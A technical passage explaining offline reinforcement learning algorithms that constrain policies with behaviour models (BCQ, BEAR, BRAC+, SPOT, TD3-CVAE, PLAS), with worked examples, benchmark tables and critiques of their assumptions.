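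Random outcomes also break the guarantee, through the model bias described earlier. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, while each of ten risky actions gives 10 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise nothing. The dataset holds one attempt at each. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one risky attempt succeeded, in which case BCQL values that action at 10 and selects it over the safe one, although the risky action's true value is 1. The policy is batch-constrained and the data are coherent, but the maximum selects actions that happened to have good outcomes in the dataset, much as unrestricted Q-learning selects actions whose values happen to be extrapolated too high.

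Even in a deterministic environment, the rule achieves little when the data are sparse. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 10-by-10 maze with four recorded journeys through 57 states. BCQL reached the goal from only 11 of those states, no more than behaviour cloning, because few states had more than one recorded action. Their alternative lets the agent move to any recorded state within reach, even if the data don't contain that move, and it reached the goal from all 57. They also prove that it never does worse than BCQL in deterministic environments. The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the set of reachable states. In a maze these are the adjacent squares, but for a robot the algorithm has to estimate them with learned dynamics models.

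With continuous states, the data usually contain only one action per state, so BCQL has no alternatives to choose from. The deep version therefore uses a conditional VAE, which can propose actions recorded in similar states.

### Deep BCQ step by step

Deep BCQ trains four networks: the CVAE, two critics $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and a perturbation network $\xi$ that makes small adjustments to generated actions. The critics and the perturbation network each have a slowly updated copy, marked with a prime below, for computing targets. One training step runs as follows:

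1. Draw 100 transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset.
2. Update the CVAE on the recorded pairs $(s,a)$.
3. For each next state $s'$, decode $n = 10$ actions $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$ from clipped draws of the latent variable.
4. Adjust each action: $\tilde a_i = a_i + \xi'(s',a_i)$. The network's last layer keeps every coordinate of the adjustment between $-\Phi$ and $\Phi$.
5. Score all ten actions with both critic copies and compute the target, with $\lambda = 0.75$:

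$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i}\Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q'_j(s',\tilde a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q'_j(s',\tilde a_i)\Big]$$

   If $s'$ is terminal, $y = r$.

6. Move both critics towards this same $y$ by reducing the squared error.
7. Decode one action $a$ in each recorded state $s$, and update $\xi$ to raise $Q_1(s, a + \xi(s,a))$.
8. Move each copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards its original.

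To act, the agent decodes ten actions in the current state, adjusts them and takes the one with the highest $Q_1$. Because the ten are drawn at random each time, the agent may act differently in the same state. According to a warning in the documentation of d3rlpy, a software library that includes BCQ, this could affect performance in production.

Implementations also differ in ways that may not be apparent from a published score. In the code documented by Tianshou, another library, the target calculation omits step 4, so the critics learn from unadjusted actions even though the agent acts on adjusted ones.

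### One target worked through

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 and there are three candidate actions instead of ten:

| Candidate | Critic estimates | $0.75 \times$ lower $+\ 0.25 \times$ higher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 12 | 10.50 |
| B | 11 and 11.2 | 11.05 |
| C | 9 and 16 | 10.75 |

Candidate B has the highest weighted value, so the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 11.05 = 11.94$. Taking the maximum over all six estimates would instead give a target of $1 + 0.99 \times 16 = 16.84$.

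With $\lambda = 0.75$, the weighted value equals the average of the two estimates minus a quarter of the gap between them. Candidate C has the highest average, 12.5, but its gap of 7 reduces its weighted value by 1.75. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would use only the lower estimate, as in Clipped Double Q-learning, the earlier method that BCQ adapts.

The penalty would not stop candidate C from setting the target if the critics had valued it at 9 and 18, because its weighted value would be 11.25. The two critics are also trained on the same batches and targets, so both can give nearly the same wrong value, which then receives almost no penalty. Fujimoto and colleagues expected the weighting to steer the policy towards states that the data cover, but their ablations do not test the weighting separately.

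### Between cloning and Q-learning

The number of samples $n$ and the perturbation bound $\Phi$ determine how far BCQ can depart from the data. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the policy outputs one sample from the CVAE, which is behaviour cloning. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ approaches the full range of actions, the policy approaches that of Q-learning, which maximises over all actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this control as one of BCQ's advantages.

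The effect of $n$ is easy to calculate. If the CVAE generates a certain kind of action with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ samples is of that kind with probability $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Probability per sample | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Increasing $n$ raises the chance of sampling a good action that the data collectors rarely took, but it equally raises the chance of sampling a rare generator error, such as an action halfway between two drivers' choices. The critic chooses between these actions, although its estimates are least reliable for them. The sampling constraint therefore weakens gradually as $n$ rises, with no sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

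By default, Tianshou samples 10 actions to compute the target and 100 when the agent acts, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues used 10 for both. Tianshou's agent therefore picks the highest estimate from more actions than the policy whose value the critics learned.

Sampling alone refines an action slowly. On Hopper, only 1/8,000 of the action space lies within 0.05 of a given target in all three torques. Generated actions cluster, so they land in such a small region more often than uniform draws would, but each added dimension still makes a close match rarer. The perturbation network instead uses the critic's gradient to adjust an action directly. d3rlpy sets $\Phi = 0.05$ by default, so on Hopper each torque can move by at most 2.5 per cent of its range in either direction.

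*EMaQ* (2020) drops the perturbation network on the grounds that a good behaviour model and enough samples make it unnecessary. This also removes the setting $\Phi$ and leaves $n$ as the only control. At $n = 1$ the critic learns the value of the behaviour policy, and larger values of $n$ move it towards Q-learning. The method relies even more on the generator, because nothing can correct a sample that narrowly misses a good action.

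### Tests on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ with DDPG, with a version of Deep Q-Network (DQN) that divides each torque into ten levels, and with two kinds of behaviour cloning, one of which used BCQ's CVAE. They ran the comparison on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with five random seeds and kept BCQ's settings the same throughout. Three of the four tasks were the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation experiments on which DDPG had failed. In the fourth, *imperfect demonstrations*, the dataset held only 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and added noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.3)$, to its other actions.

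BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy in all four tasks, and its value estimates stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and DQN. Behaviour cloning did best on the imitation task, as expected when every recorded action comes from an expert. With imperfect demonstrations, cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning both did poorly, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator. This is the best evidence that BCQ does more than imitate, because it had to distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones.

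The final-buffer result is weaker evidence for the constraint. BCQ was compared there with the average return of the episodes in the buffer, which include early, unskilled ones and the effects of heavy noise. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) reports a similar experiment that added TD3, a successor to DDPG that also uses the lower of two critics' estimates. TD3 has no behaviour model, yet it did about as well as BCQ and significantly better than both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data. Much of BCQ's lead over DDPG on varied data may therefore come from its two critics. That explanation is harder to apply to the imitation task, whose data contain little except expert actions.

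Fujimoto and colleagues published their results as learning curves. For D4RL, Hepburn and colleagues list these normalised scores:

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 22.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper medium | 56.8 | 60.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 54.2 | 85.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 25.5 | 60.7 |
| Walker2d medium | 39.4 | 73.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 90.5 | 94.5 |
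| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 34.5 | 41.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 66.6 | 87.8 |
| **Average** | **48.0** | **66.9** |

BCQ scores higher on every dataset, though by only about four points on three of them. Two later methods average higher than BCQ. TD3+BC, which adds a cloning penalty to TD3, averages 75.3, and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which learns values without evaluating any action outside the dataset, averages 77.0.

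On AntMaze, BCQ scores 0 in all four medium and large mazes, while IQL scores between 40 and 71. IQL learns only from recorded actions, so staying close to the data cannot by itself explain BCQ's failure.

BCQ's consistency across training runs may matter more in practice than its average score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compared it with CQL and TD3+BC over five seeds. The figures below are percentage changes from a baseline policy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets:

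| Measure | BCQ | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimated from logged data | +10.5 (0.3) | +23.0 (2.8) | +9.9 (1.1) |
| Time spent throttling the flow | −7.7 (0.3) | −3.2 (3.3) | −0.6 (3.7) |
| Average immediate reward | +0.6 (2.7) | −114.2 (104.7) | −2.9 (5.4) |

CQL has by far the highest estimated value but also a large drop in immediate reward, so the estimate is hard to take at face value. BCQ's estimated gain is modest, but its results vary little across seeds, and it reduced throttling the most.

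### Ablations and an unstable critic

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the perturbation network by varying $\Phi$ on the imitation task. Larger values clearly reduced performance and made the critics less stable, which is consistent with the policy moving away from expert actions towards ones whose values the critics overestimated. This experiment cannot show which $\Phi$ is best for mixed data, because almost any departure from purely expert data is harmful. They suggest making $\Phi$ small enough to keep actions near the generated ones but large enough to allow some learning when the dataset includes exploratory actions.

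*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* also tests whether an ensemble of critics could replace the generative model. Critics trained on different batches should disagree about actions missing from the data, so a policy that minimises their disagreement should stay close to recorded actions. On Hopper, with a million expert transitions, ensembles of 4 and 10 critics both failed to keep the policy to the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Their value estimates were stable, however, which suggests that ensembles can prevent extreme errors without identifying precisely which actions the data support. Expert data was also an easy case for an ensemble, because the policy could ignore value and simply imitate. On mixed data, the policy would need a carefully tuned balance between value and disagreement.

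BCQ was also tested at the opposite extreme, on 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour in two toy tasks, the pendulum and the two-joint arm. Imitation is useless on such data. BCQ and DDPG both learned the two tasks, but BCQ had more stable value estimates on the pendulum and performed better on the arm. The CVAE needed extra regularisation because there were so few samples. A behaviour model trained on random actions rules out very few actions, so these tasks mainly show that BCQ can learn without expert data.

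The late instability on HalfCheetah arose in the concurrent task, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generator caused it. It affected only some seeds, and BCQ still performed well in those runs. They attribute this to the parts of the algorithm that resemble behavioural cloning, which let the agent choose among roughly plausible actions even when the critic is poor. BCQ can therefore achieve a good return in the simulator even when its critic's estimates are wrong, so anyone who uses it should monitor those estimates separately.

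### Discrete BCQ

With a small number of possible actions, as in a video game, a classifier can estimate the probability of each one directly, and BCQ needs neither a VAE nor a perturbation network. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network $G(a|s)$ to predict the recorded action and allow only actions whose probability is high enough relative to the most likely one:

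$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\;G(a|s)/\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a|s)\,>\,\tau} Q(s,a), \qquad \tau = 0.3$$

Suppose four actions have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.14, and Q-values of 3, 5, 4 and 9. The cut-off is $0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.15$, which removes the fourth action. The policy then picks the second. The cut-off scales with the highest probability because a fixed cut-off of 0.15 would remove every action in a state where the data collectors chose evenly among ten.

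In training, the critic selects the best permitted action at the next state, and a slowly updated copy of the critic evaluates that action for the target. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives Q-learning. Setting $\tau = 1$ is meant to give imitation, but the strict inequality would then exclude even the most likely action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) avoids this problem by writing the rule with $\ge$. With $\tau = 1$, the policy always takes the most common action, whereas continuous BCQ, when reduced to cloning, samples actions from the CVAE.

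According to the survey, BCQ cannot discover an optimal action that the behaviour policy never takes, however large the dataset. The threshold can also exclude actions that the data cover well. If the data collectors took the best action 10 per cent of the time and another action 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.17 and the rule excludes the best action, even if the dataset holds 100,000 examples of it. With ten samples, continuous BCQ would include such an action among its candidates about two-thirds of the time.

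The choice of behaviour model and threshold matters, and users adjust both. For sepsis treatment, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) estimated action probabilities from the nearest recorded cases and searched over eight thresholds. The more common approach is to train a classifier alongside the critic, so the set of permitted actions can change during training. A fixed estimate avoids this and lets users apply the same behaviour model in training and evaluation.

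### Atari results

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari games. For each game, they trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, then used it to collect 10 million new transitions. The agent chose random actions 20 per cent of the time in 80 per cent of episodes, and hardly ever in the remaining episodes. They trained every offline method on these data with three seeds.

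BCQ outperformed the other offline methods in every game. Ordinary DQN did poorly, as did two more recent variants: QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of returns, and REM, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates. QR-DQN was the best of these three but usually scored below the noisy behaviour policy. KL-Control, which penalises departures from a behaviour model, often began well, but then its performance collapsed as its value estimates diverged downwards.

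On most games, however, BCQ only matched the original DQN agent without its noise. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline reinforcement learning. The threshold makes this outcome almost inevitable. In a game with four actions, an agent that acts at random 20 per cent of the time takes its preferred action with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The ratio of the smaller probability to the larger is about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.3, and it shrinks as the number of actions grows. A perfect behaviour model would therefore permit only the DQN's preferred action in every state, and BCQ could improve on the DQN only where the fitted model assigned substantial probability to more than one action.

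Agarwal and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about unconstrained methods. They saved the 50 million transitions that each DQN agent experienced while learning one of 60 Atari games, and trained new agents on these records. Without a behaviour model, offline QR-DQN beat the fully trained DQN on 45 games and REM did so on 49. However, the researchers used test runs in the games to decide when performance had peaked, which a truly offline learner could not do.

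The disagreement probably comes from the variety of the data. A DQN's complete training history contains the choices of many different policies, from beginner to expert, while the benchmark data came from one policy with added noise. The size of the dataset does not explain the disagreement. In a test on five games, QR-DQN and REM still performed about as well as the online DQN on most of them with a random tenth of the DQN data, or 5 million transitions, which is half as many as in the nine-game benchmark. Performance collapsed only at 1 per cent.

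Results on RL Unplugged, a later benchmark with varied DQN data for 46 Atari games, fit this explanation. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, list the following scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is the online DQN:

| Method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.3 | 48.5 |
| DQN, trained offline | 86.2 | 89.5 |
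| BCQ | 107.5 | 120.0 |
| REM | 107.9 | 113.5 |
| Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) | 155.6 | 271.2 |
| MuZero Unplugged | 265.3 | 595.5 |

On these data BCQ beats the online DQN, but it no longer has its large lead over REM. CRR, which clones only the recorded actions that its critic rates well, scores considerably higher than both. MuZero Unplugged scores highest, without any behaviour constraint, by planning with a learned model of the game.

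## Training an actor under a VAE constraint

BCQ generates and scores a batch of candidate actions at every step because it has no single network that maps a state to a finished action. The alternative is to train an ordinary actor on the critic's estimates and constrain it with the fitted behaviour model. When Wu and colleagues timed a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode, two actors trained this way ran more than twice as fast as BCQ with 100 candidates.

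*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a general template for such methods, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC):

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[d\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big)\big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two policies are. Training usually replaces the limit with a penalty in the actor's objective. The penalty's weight is either fixed or set by dual gradient descent, which raises it while the actor exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The choice of $d$ matters most when the policies that collected the data performed poorly.

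### Matching the support or the distribution

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy takes a useless action, worth 0, 95 per cent of the time and a good action, worth 10, the other 5 per cent. A thousand visits to that state give about 50 examples of the good action, which should be enough to learn its value. How often the learned policy may take it depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Share of the good action | Expected value |
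|---|---|---|
| Copy the behaviour policy | 5% | 0.5 |
| KL divergence from the behaviour policy at most 0.5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| KL divergence at most 1 | 56% | 5.6 |
| Any action with a probability above 1% | 100% | 10 |
| Any action with a probability above 10% | 0% | 0 |

The constraints in the KL rows limit the distance between two distributions, so the policy has to keep some probability on the useless action. If a task needs the good action ten times in a row, a policy that takes it 38 per cent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 17,000. The constraints in the last two rows restrict only the support, so they forbid rare actions and let the policy choose freely among the rest. These two rows also show how much the result depends on the threshold.

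Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, make the case for constraining the support. Let $\Pi$ be the set of permitted policies. They bound the eventual gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s)-V^*(s)|\big]\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\big]+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big]$$

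$\delta$ bounds the critic's error in fitting its targets, and the outer average is over the data's state distribution $\mu$. $C(\Pi)$ grows as permitted policies reach states that are rarer in the data, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the loss from excluding the best policy. Permitting more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$. The overall bound explains this trade-off but is far too loose for choosing a threshold, because the factor in front is 9,900 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

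The argument also holds only if the critic is about as accurate on rare supported actions as on common ones. Kumar and colleagues expect large networks to meet this condition, because any action within the support has some training examples nearby. The training mismatch that Fujimoto and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt this, since a loss averaged over the dataset gives rare actions little weight. Kumar and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting the critic's loss by the inverse of the fitted behaviour density, but it made little difference.

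### BEAR: comparing samples

Kumar and colleagues call their algorithm bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR). It measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples and needs no densities. With actions $x$ from the actor and $y$ from a model of the behaviour policy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{xx}-2\,\bar k_{xy}+\bar k_{yy}$$

The kernel $k$ is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical actions and falls with distance. $\bar k_{xy}$ is its average over all pairs of an actor sample and a behaviour sample. The other two terms are its averages over all pairs within the actor samples and within the behaviour samples, including each action paired with itself. Kumar and colleagues mostly used the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|/\sigma)$ with $\sigma$ at 10 or 20.

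At each training step, BEAR computes the critic's target much as BCQ does, but it samples the candidate actions from the actor. It then updates the actor to raise the lowest of several critics' value estimates while keeping the average MMD below 0.05, using dual gradient descent to set the weight on the MMD constraint. At test time, BEAR still samples several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

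With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it would seem to be a distribution constraint. Kumar and colleagues rely on what happens with very few samples. Their simulations compared a normal distribution with itself and with a uniform distribution over the same range. With ten or fewer samples, the uniform one could score slightly lower, so the penalty hardly depended on the shape of the distribution. The same effect appears in a calculation for a one-dimensional action, a standard normal behaviour policy and a Laplacian kernel with $\sigma = 10$. The table gives the average squared MMD for three actors:

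| Samples from each policy | Copies the behaviour policy | Always takes the central action | Always takes an action three standard deviations out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

With five samples, the penalty is small when the actor concentrates on one well-supported action and large when it leaves the support. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, four samples worked somewhat better than ten.

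Using few samples also makes the threshold hard to interpret. An actor that copies the behaviour policy perfectly has a squared MMD of 0.04 in the table, so its MMD is about 0.2, four times the limit of 0.05. Narrower data would give a lower figure. This bias may be one reason BEAR almost never satisfied its constraint in practice, a finding that *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) credits to the BRAC study.

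A more serious problem arises when the data contain separate modes, as with the two drivers who steered −0.8 and +0.8 around an obstacle. With many samples and the same Laplacian kernel, an actor that always copies the left-hand driver has a squared MMD of 0.074, and one that steers straight into the obstacle has only slightly more, 0.080. A Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 20$ reverses the order and gives the collision a value of almost zero. Zhou and colleagues found the same failure in simulation. Whenever the kernel was wide, the MMD was lowest in the gap between two clusters of actions. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) reports the same failure and also tests an MMD penalty on D4RL. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which mix two policies, an actor with this penalty did no better than behaviour cloning.

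Kumar and colleagues' own tests avoided this case, because each dataset came from a single policy. They used a million transitions from a random, a partly trained or an optimal policy, with five seeds:

- On data from the partly trained policy, BEAR clearly beat BCQ and ordinary TD3, and BCQ stayed close to behaviour cloning.
- On random data, TD3 often did well without any constraint, since no action is out of distribution there, while BCQ did poorly.
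- On optimal data, TD3 failed and BCQ did well.

BEAR learned from all three kinds of data, but its performance sometimes declined in long runs. With a KL penalty instead of MMD, results were worse on Hopper and Walker2d even after extensive tuning, and the Q-values often diverged.

The behaviour samples in these experiments came from a Gaussian model squashed into the permitted range, according to Kumar and colleagues' appendix. Zhang and colleagues, however, list BEAR among the methods that use a conditional VAE. The MMD works with either model because it needs only samples.

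### BRAC+: a bound on the KL divergence

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite verdict on the KL divergence. In their tests it usually did better than MMD, with the largest advantage on medium-expert data. Computing it requires the log-density of the behaviour policy, for which a VAE gives only a lower bound, the ELBO. Putting the ELBO in place of the log-density gives an upper bound on the divergence:

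$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a|s)-\mathrm{ELBO}(s,a)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues then rewrite the right-hand side as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;z\sim q(z|a,s)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p(\cdot|z,s)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

If the actor, encoder and decoder all output normal distributions, both terms have closed forms. The estimate then has much lower variance than one computed from sampled log-densities.

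The paper treats the two expressions as equal, but they differ. The first scores each action with a latent value encoded from that action. The second averages over fresh actions from the actor but uses a latent value encoded from a different action. This is still an upper bound, because the ELBO inequality holds for any distribution over $z$, but it is generally looser. The difference is small when the actor's distribution is narrow.

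A second shortcut is to treat the gap between the bound and the true divergence as a constant that can be included in the threshold $\epsilon$. But the gap depends on the actor's actions, so it changes during training. It is probably widest for actions unlike those in the encoder's training data. The bound therefore overstates how far unfamiliar actions are from the data, which makes the constraint too strict rather than too loose.

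BRAC+ also fixes the actor's entropy $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how spread out its actions are. This changes what the constraint means, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=-\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_\beta(a|s)\big]$$

When $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is constant, limiting the divergence is equivalent to setting a minimum for the average log-density of the actor's actions. The actor can concentrate on a rare good action if the limit is generous enough. In the earlier example, choosing the good action instead of the useless one raises the divergence by $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.9$ nats. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at the smallest achievable divergence plus an allowance, which was 3.0 for random and medium-replay data, 0.2 for medium-expert data and as high as 7.0 for HalfCheetah medium.

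Q-values can be unstable even when the policy stays close to the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the critic generalises, the estimated value of such a policy rises after every update. This can happen when the critic's estimates slope upwards towards poorly covered actions. Their method therefore penalises the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action, more heavily where the policy is further from the data. Without this penalty, the Q-values diverged on three of six datasets. The paper says that the penalty guarantees convergence, but the theorem shows only that values can grow without it. In one test, on Hopper medium-replay with MMD, the penalty lowered the score, apparently by suppressing correct extrapolation.

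### SPOT: penalising low density

Supported Policy Optimization (SPOT), the method of Wu and colleagues, applies the density constraint to a deterministic actor. It starts from the requirement that the actor's action in every state have a log-density above $\log\epsilon$. Since nobody can enforce a separate constraint in each of infinitely many states, Wu and colleagues constrain the average over the dataset and then turn that constraint into a penalty. The actor minimises

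$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\bar Q}-\lambda\,\widehat{\log\pi_\beta}(\pi(s)|s)\right]$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average absolute Q-value in the batch and the ELBO stands in for the log-density. The VAE trains first, for 100,000 steps, and its weights then stay fixed. During actor training, the gradient of the penalty flows back through the decoder and encoder to the action, and from there into the actor. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary TD3.

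The earlier example, with $\bar Q$ left out, shows how this differs from a KL penalty on a stochastic policy. With a weight of 3, the KL penalty gives a policy that takes the good action 60 per cent of the time. SPOT's deterministic actor always takes the good action, because the gain of 10 exceeds the extra penalty of $3\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 8.8$.

SPOT still only approximates a support constraint. Because it averages over states, well-supported actions in some states can offset an unsupported action in another. Its penalty also favours higher-density actions even well inside the support, where a true support constraint would let the critic's values alone determine the action. Gao and colleagues remove this second effect with an on-off penalty.

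Wu and colleagues tested SPOT on version 2 of D4RL. Their scores for the three robots average over nine datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert), and those for AntMaze average over six mazes:

| Method | Three robots | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 15.3 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 36.3 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | 85.9 | 59.9 |

SPOT's lead on the robot tasks comes from the medium and medium-replay data. On medium-expert data, several other methods match or beat it. SPOT also had a tuning advantage, because Wu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset by testing up to six values in the simulator. They then trained ten new seeds for the reported scores. The baseline scores for the robot tasks came from an earlier paper. The choice of $\lambda$ matters, since training on Walker2d medium failed at 0.05 and 0.1.

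To separate the effect of the constraint's form from that of its strength, Wu and colleagues also trained several methods at various constraint strengths and plotted each score against how far the policy was from the data. SPOT scored best at almost every distance. However, they measured the distance with SPOT's own VAE, which gives SPOT an advantage.

SPOT's success on AntMaze depends on TD3 as well as the density penalty. When Wu and colleagues built SPOT on SAC instead, the score on one medium maze fell from 74.7 to about 20. They suggest TD3 helps because it adds noise to the actions in the critic's targets, which reduces the influence of any single overrated action.

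SPOT is also easy to fine-tune online, because lowering $\lambda$ to zero turns it back into TD3. Wu and colleagues trained the AntMaze agents for another million steps in the simulator while reducing $\lambda$ to a fifth of its starting value. SPOT's average score rose from 61.3 to 94.8, while IQL's rose from 63.1 to 81.7. TD3 trained from scratch failed to learn these mazes.

### TD3-CVAE: penalising reconstruction error

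An even simpler penalty drops the density estimate. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, start from a technique in online learning that adds a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar actions. Offline, they subtract the bonus. Their measure of unfamiliarity is the error when the CVAE encodes and decodes the action:

$$b(s,a)=\beta\,\|a-D(s,z)\|^2,\qquad z\ \text{encoded from}\ (s,a)$$

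The penalty $b(s,a)$ has to apply to the actions the actor proposes, because the VAE reconstructs recorded actions with little error and subtracting $b(s,a)$ from their rewards would have almost no effect. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore train the actor to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s))-b(s,\pi(s))$ and the critic to match $r+\gamma Q(s',a')-b(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the actor's action in the next state. The critic's values then include penalties for later departures from the data, whereas SPOT penalises only the actor's current choice.

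This scheme is a limiting case of KL regularisation. The KL penalty has weight $\tau$ and measures divergence from a behaviour policy whose probabilities are proportional to $\exp(-b/\tau)$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the two methods agree if every state has some action with zero error.

The reconstruction error is also one of the two terms in the ELBO. Without the KL term, it measures whether the decoder *can* produce an action, but not how often the behaviour policy takes it. In the example of the two drivers, a decoder that can output every steering angle between −0.8 and +0.8 may reconstruct 0 perfectly, so the collision receives no penalty. A collapsed decoder that always outputs 0 is worse, because it gives the collision an error of 0 and the recorded actions an error of 0.64.

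On the robot data, the reconstruction error distinguished recorded actions from altered or random ones well. It was mostly higher for random actions, actions shuffled between states and recorded actions with added noise than for unaltered recorded actions, and it grew with the noise. Random network distillation, a common exploration bonus that measures how well one network predicts the output of another with fixed random weights, barely separated these actions from recorded ones. None of the tests specifically targeted actions between two modes, where the reconstruction error is most likely to fail.

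TD3-CVAE needs two penalty weights, one for the actor and one for the critic. Rezaeifar and colleagues scaled all rewards to between 0 and 1 so that one pair of weights could work for many tasks. They tried 25 pairs and chose one for all the locomotion datasets and another for all the tasks with a simulated 24-joint hand. TD3-CVAE averaged 50.3 on locomotion, against 52.3 for CQL, and 42.6 on the hand tasks, against 40.3 for CQL and 39.6 for BCQ. Nearly all of the hand score comes from expert data and a pen-spinning task. On the human and cloned data for hammering, opening a door and moving a ball, every score is within half a point of zero.

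### PLAS: choosing a latent value

Zhou and colleagues' method, Policy in the Latent Action Space (PLAS), has no penalty at all. The actor outputs a latent value $z$ instead of an action, and the CVAE's decoder, whose weights stay fixed after its own training, turns it into one:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q\big(s,D(s,z)\big)\big],\qquad z=2\tanh\big(f_\theta(s)\big)$$

The tanh function keeps each coordinate of $z$ between −2 and 2, a range that holds 95 per cent of draws from the prior. BCQ finds a rare action only if it happens to sample it. PLAS instead follows the critic's gradient through the decoder, so it can reach any action the decoder produces from this range, however rarely the behaviour policy took it.

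Zhou and colleagues argue that the decoded action is likely to be within the support. The model's density is an average over the prior, $p(a|s)=\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[p(a|z,s)]$, so values of $z$ that are probable under the prior should decode to probable actions "in expectation". But the actor doesn't average over $z$. It settles on the one value that the critic rates highest, and that value may be an exception. Three conditions make the argument safer:

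- *The recorded actions form one cluster.* With the two drivers, a symmetric decoder turns $z=0$ into a steering angle of 0. The most probable latent value of all then gives the action nobody took. A steep decoder makes random draws near this value rare, but it does not stop an actor from choosing it on purpose.
- *The decoder has trained on the whole permitted range.* If the encoder used only part of it, the actor can pick a value from the rest, where the output is arbitrary.
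- *There are few latent coordinates.* The limit applies to each coordinate separately. Walker2d has six torques and so, by the usual rule, twelve latent coordinates. Only about three prior draws in a million lie as far from the centre as a corner of the permitted box, but the actor can output a corner in every state.

A tighter limit makes unfamiliar actions less likely but can exclude recorded ones. Zhou and colleagues tried limits from 0.5 to 3 and found that 2 worked well on most datasets, though 0.5 was best on Hopper medium-replay and HalfCheetah medium-expert.

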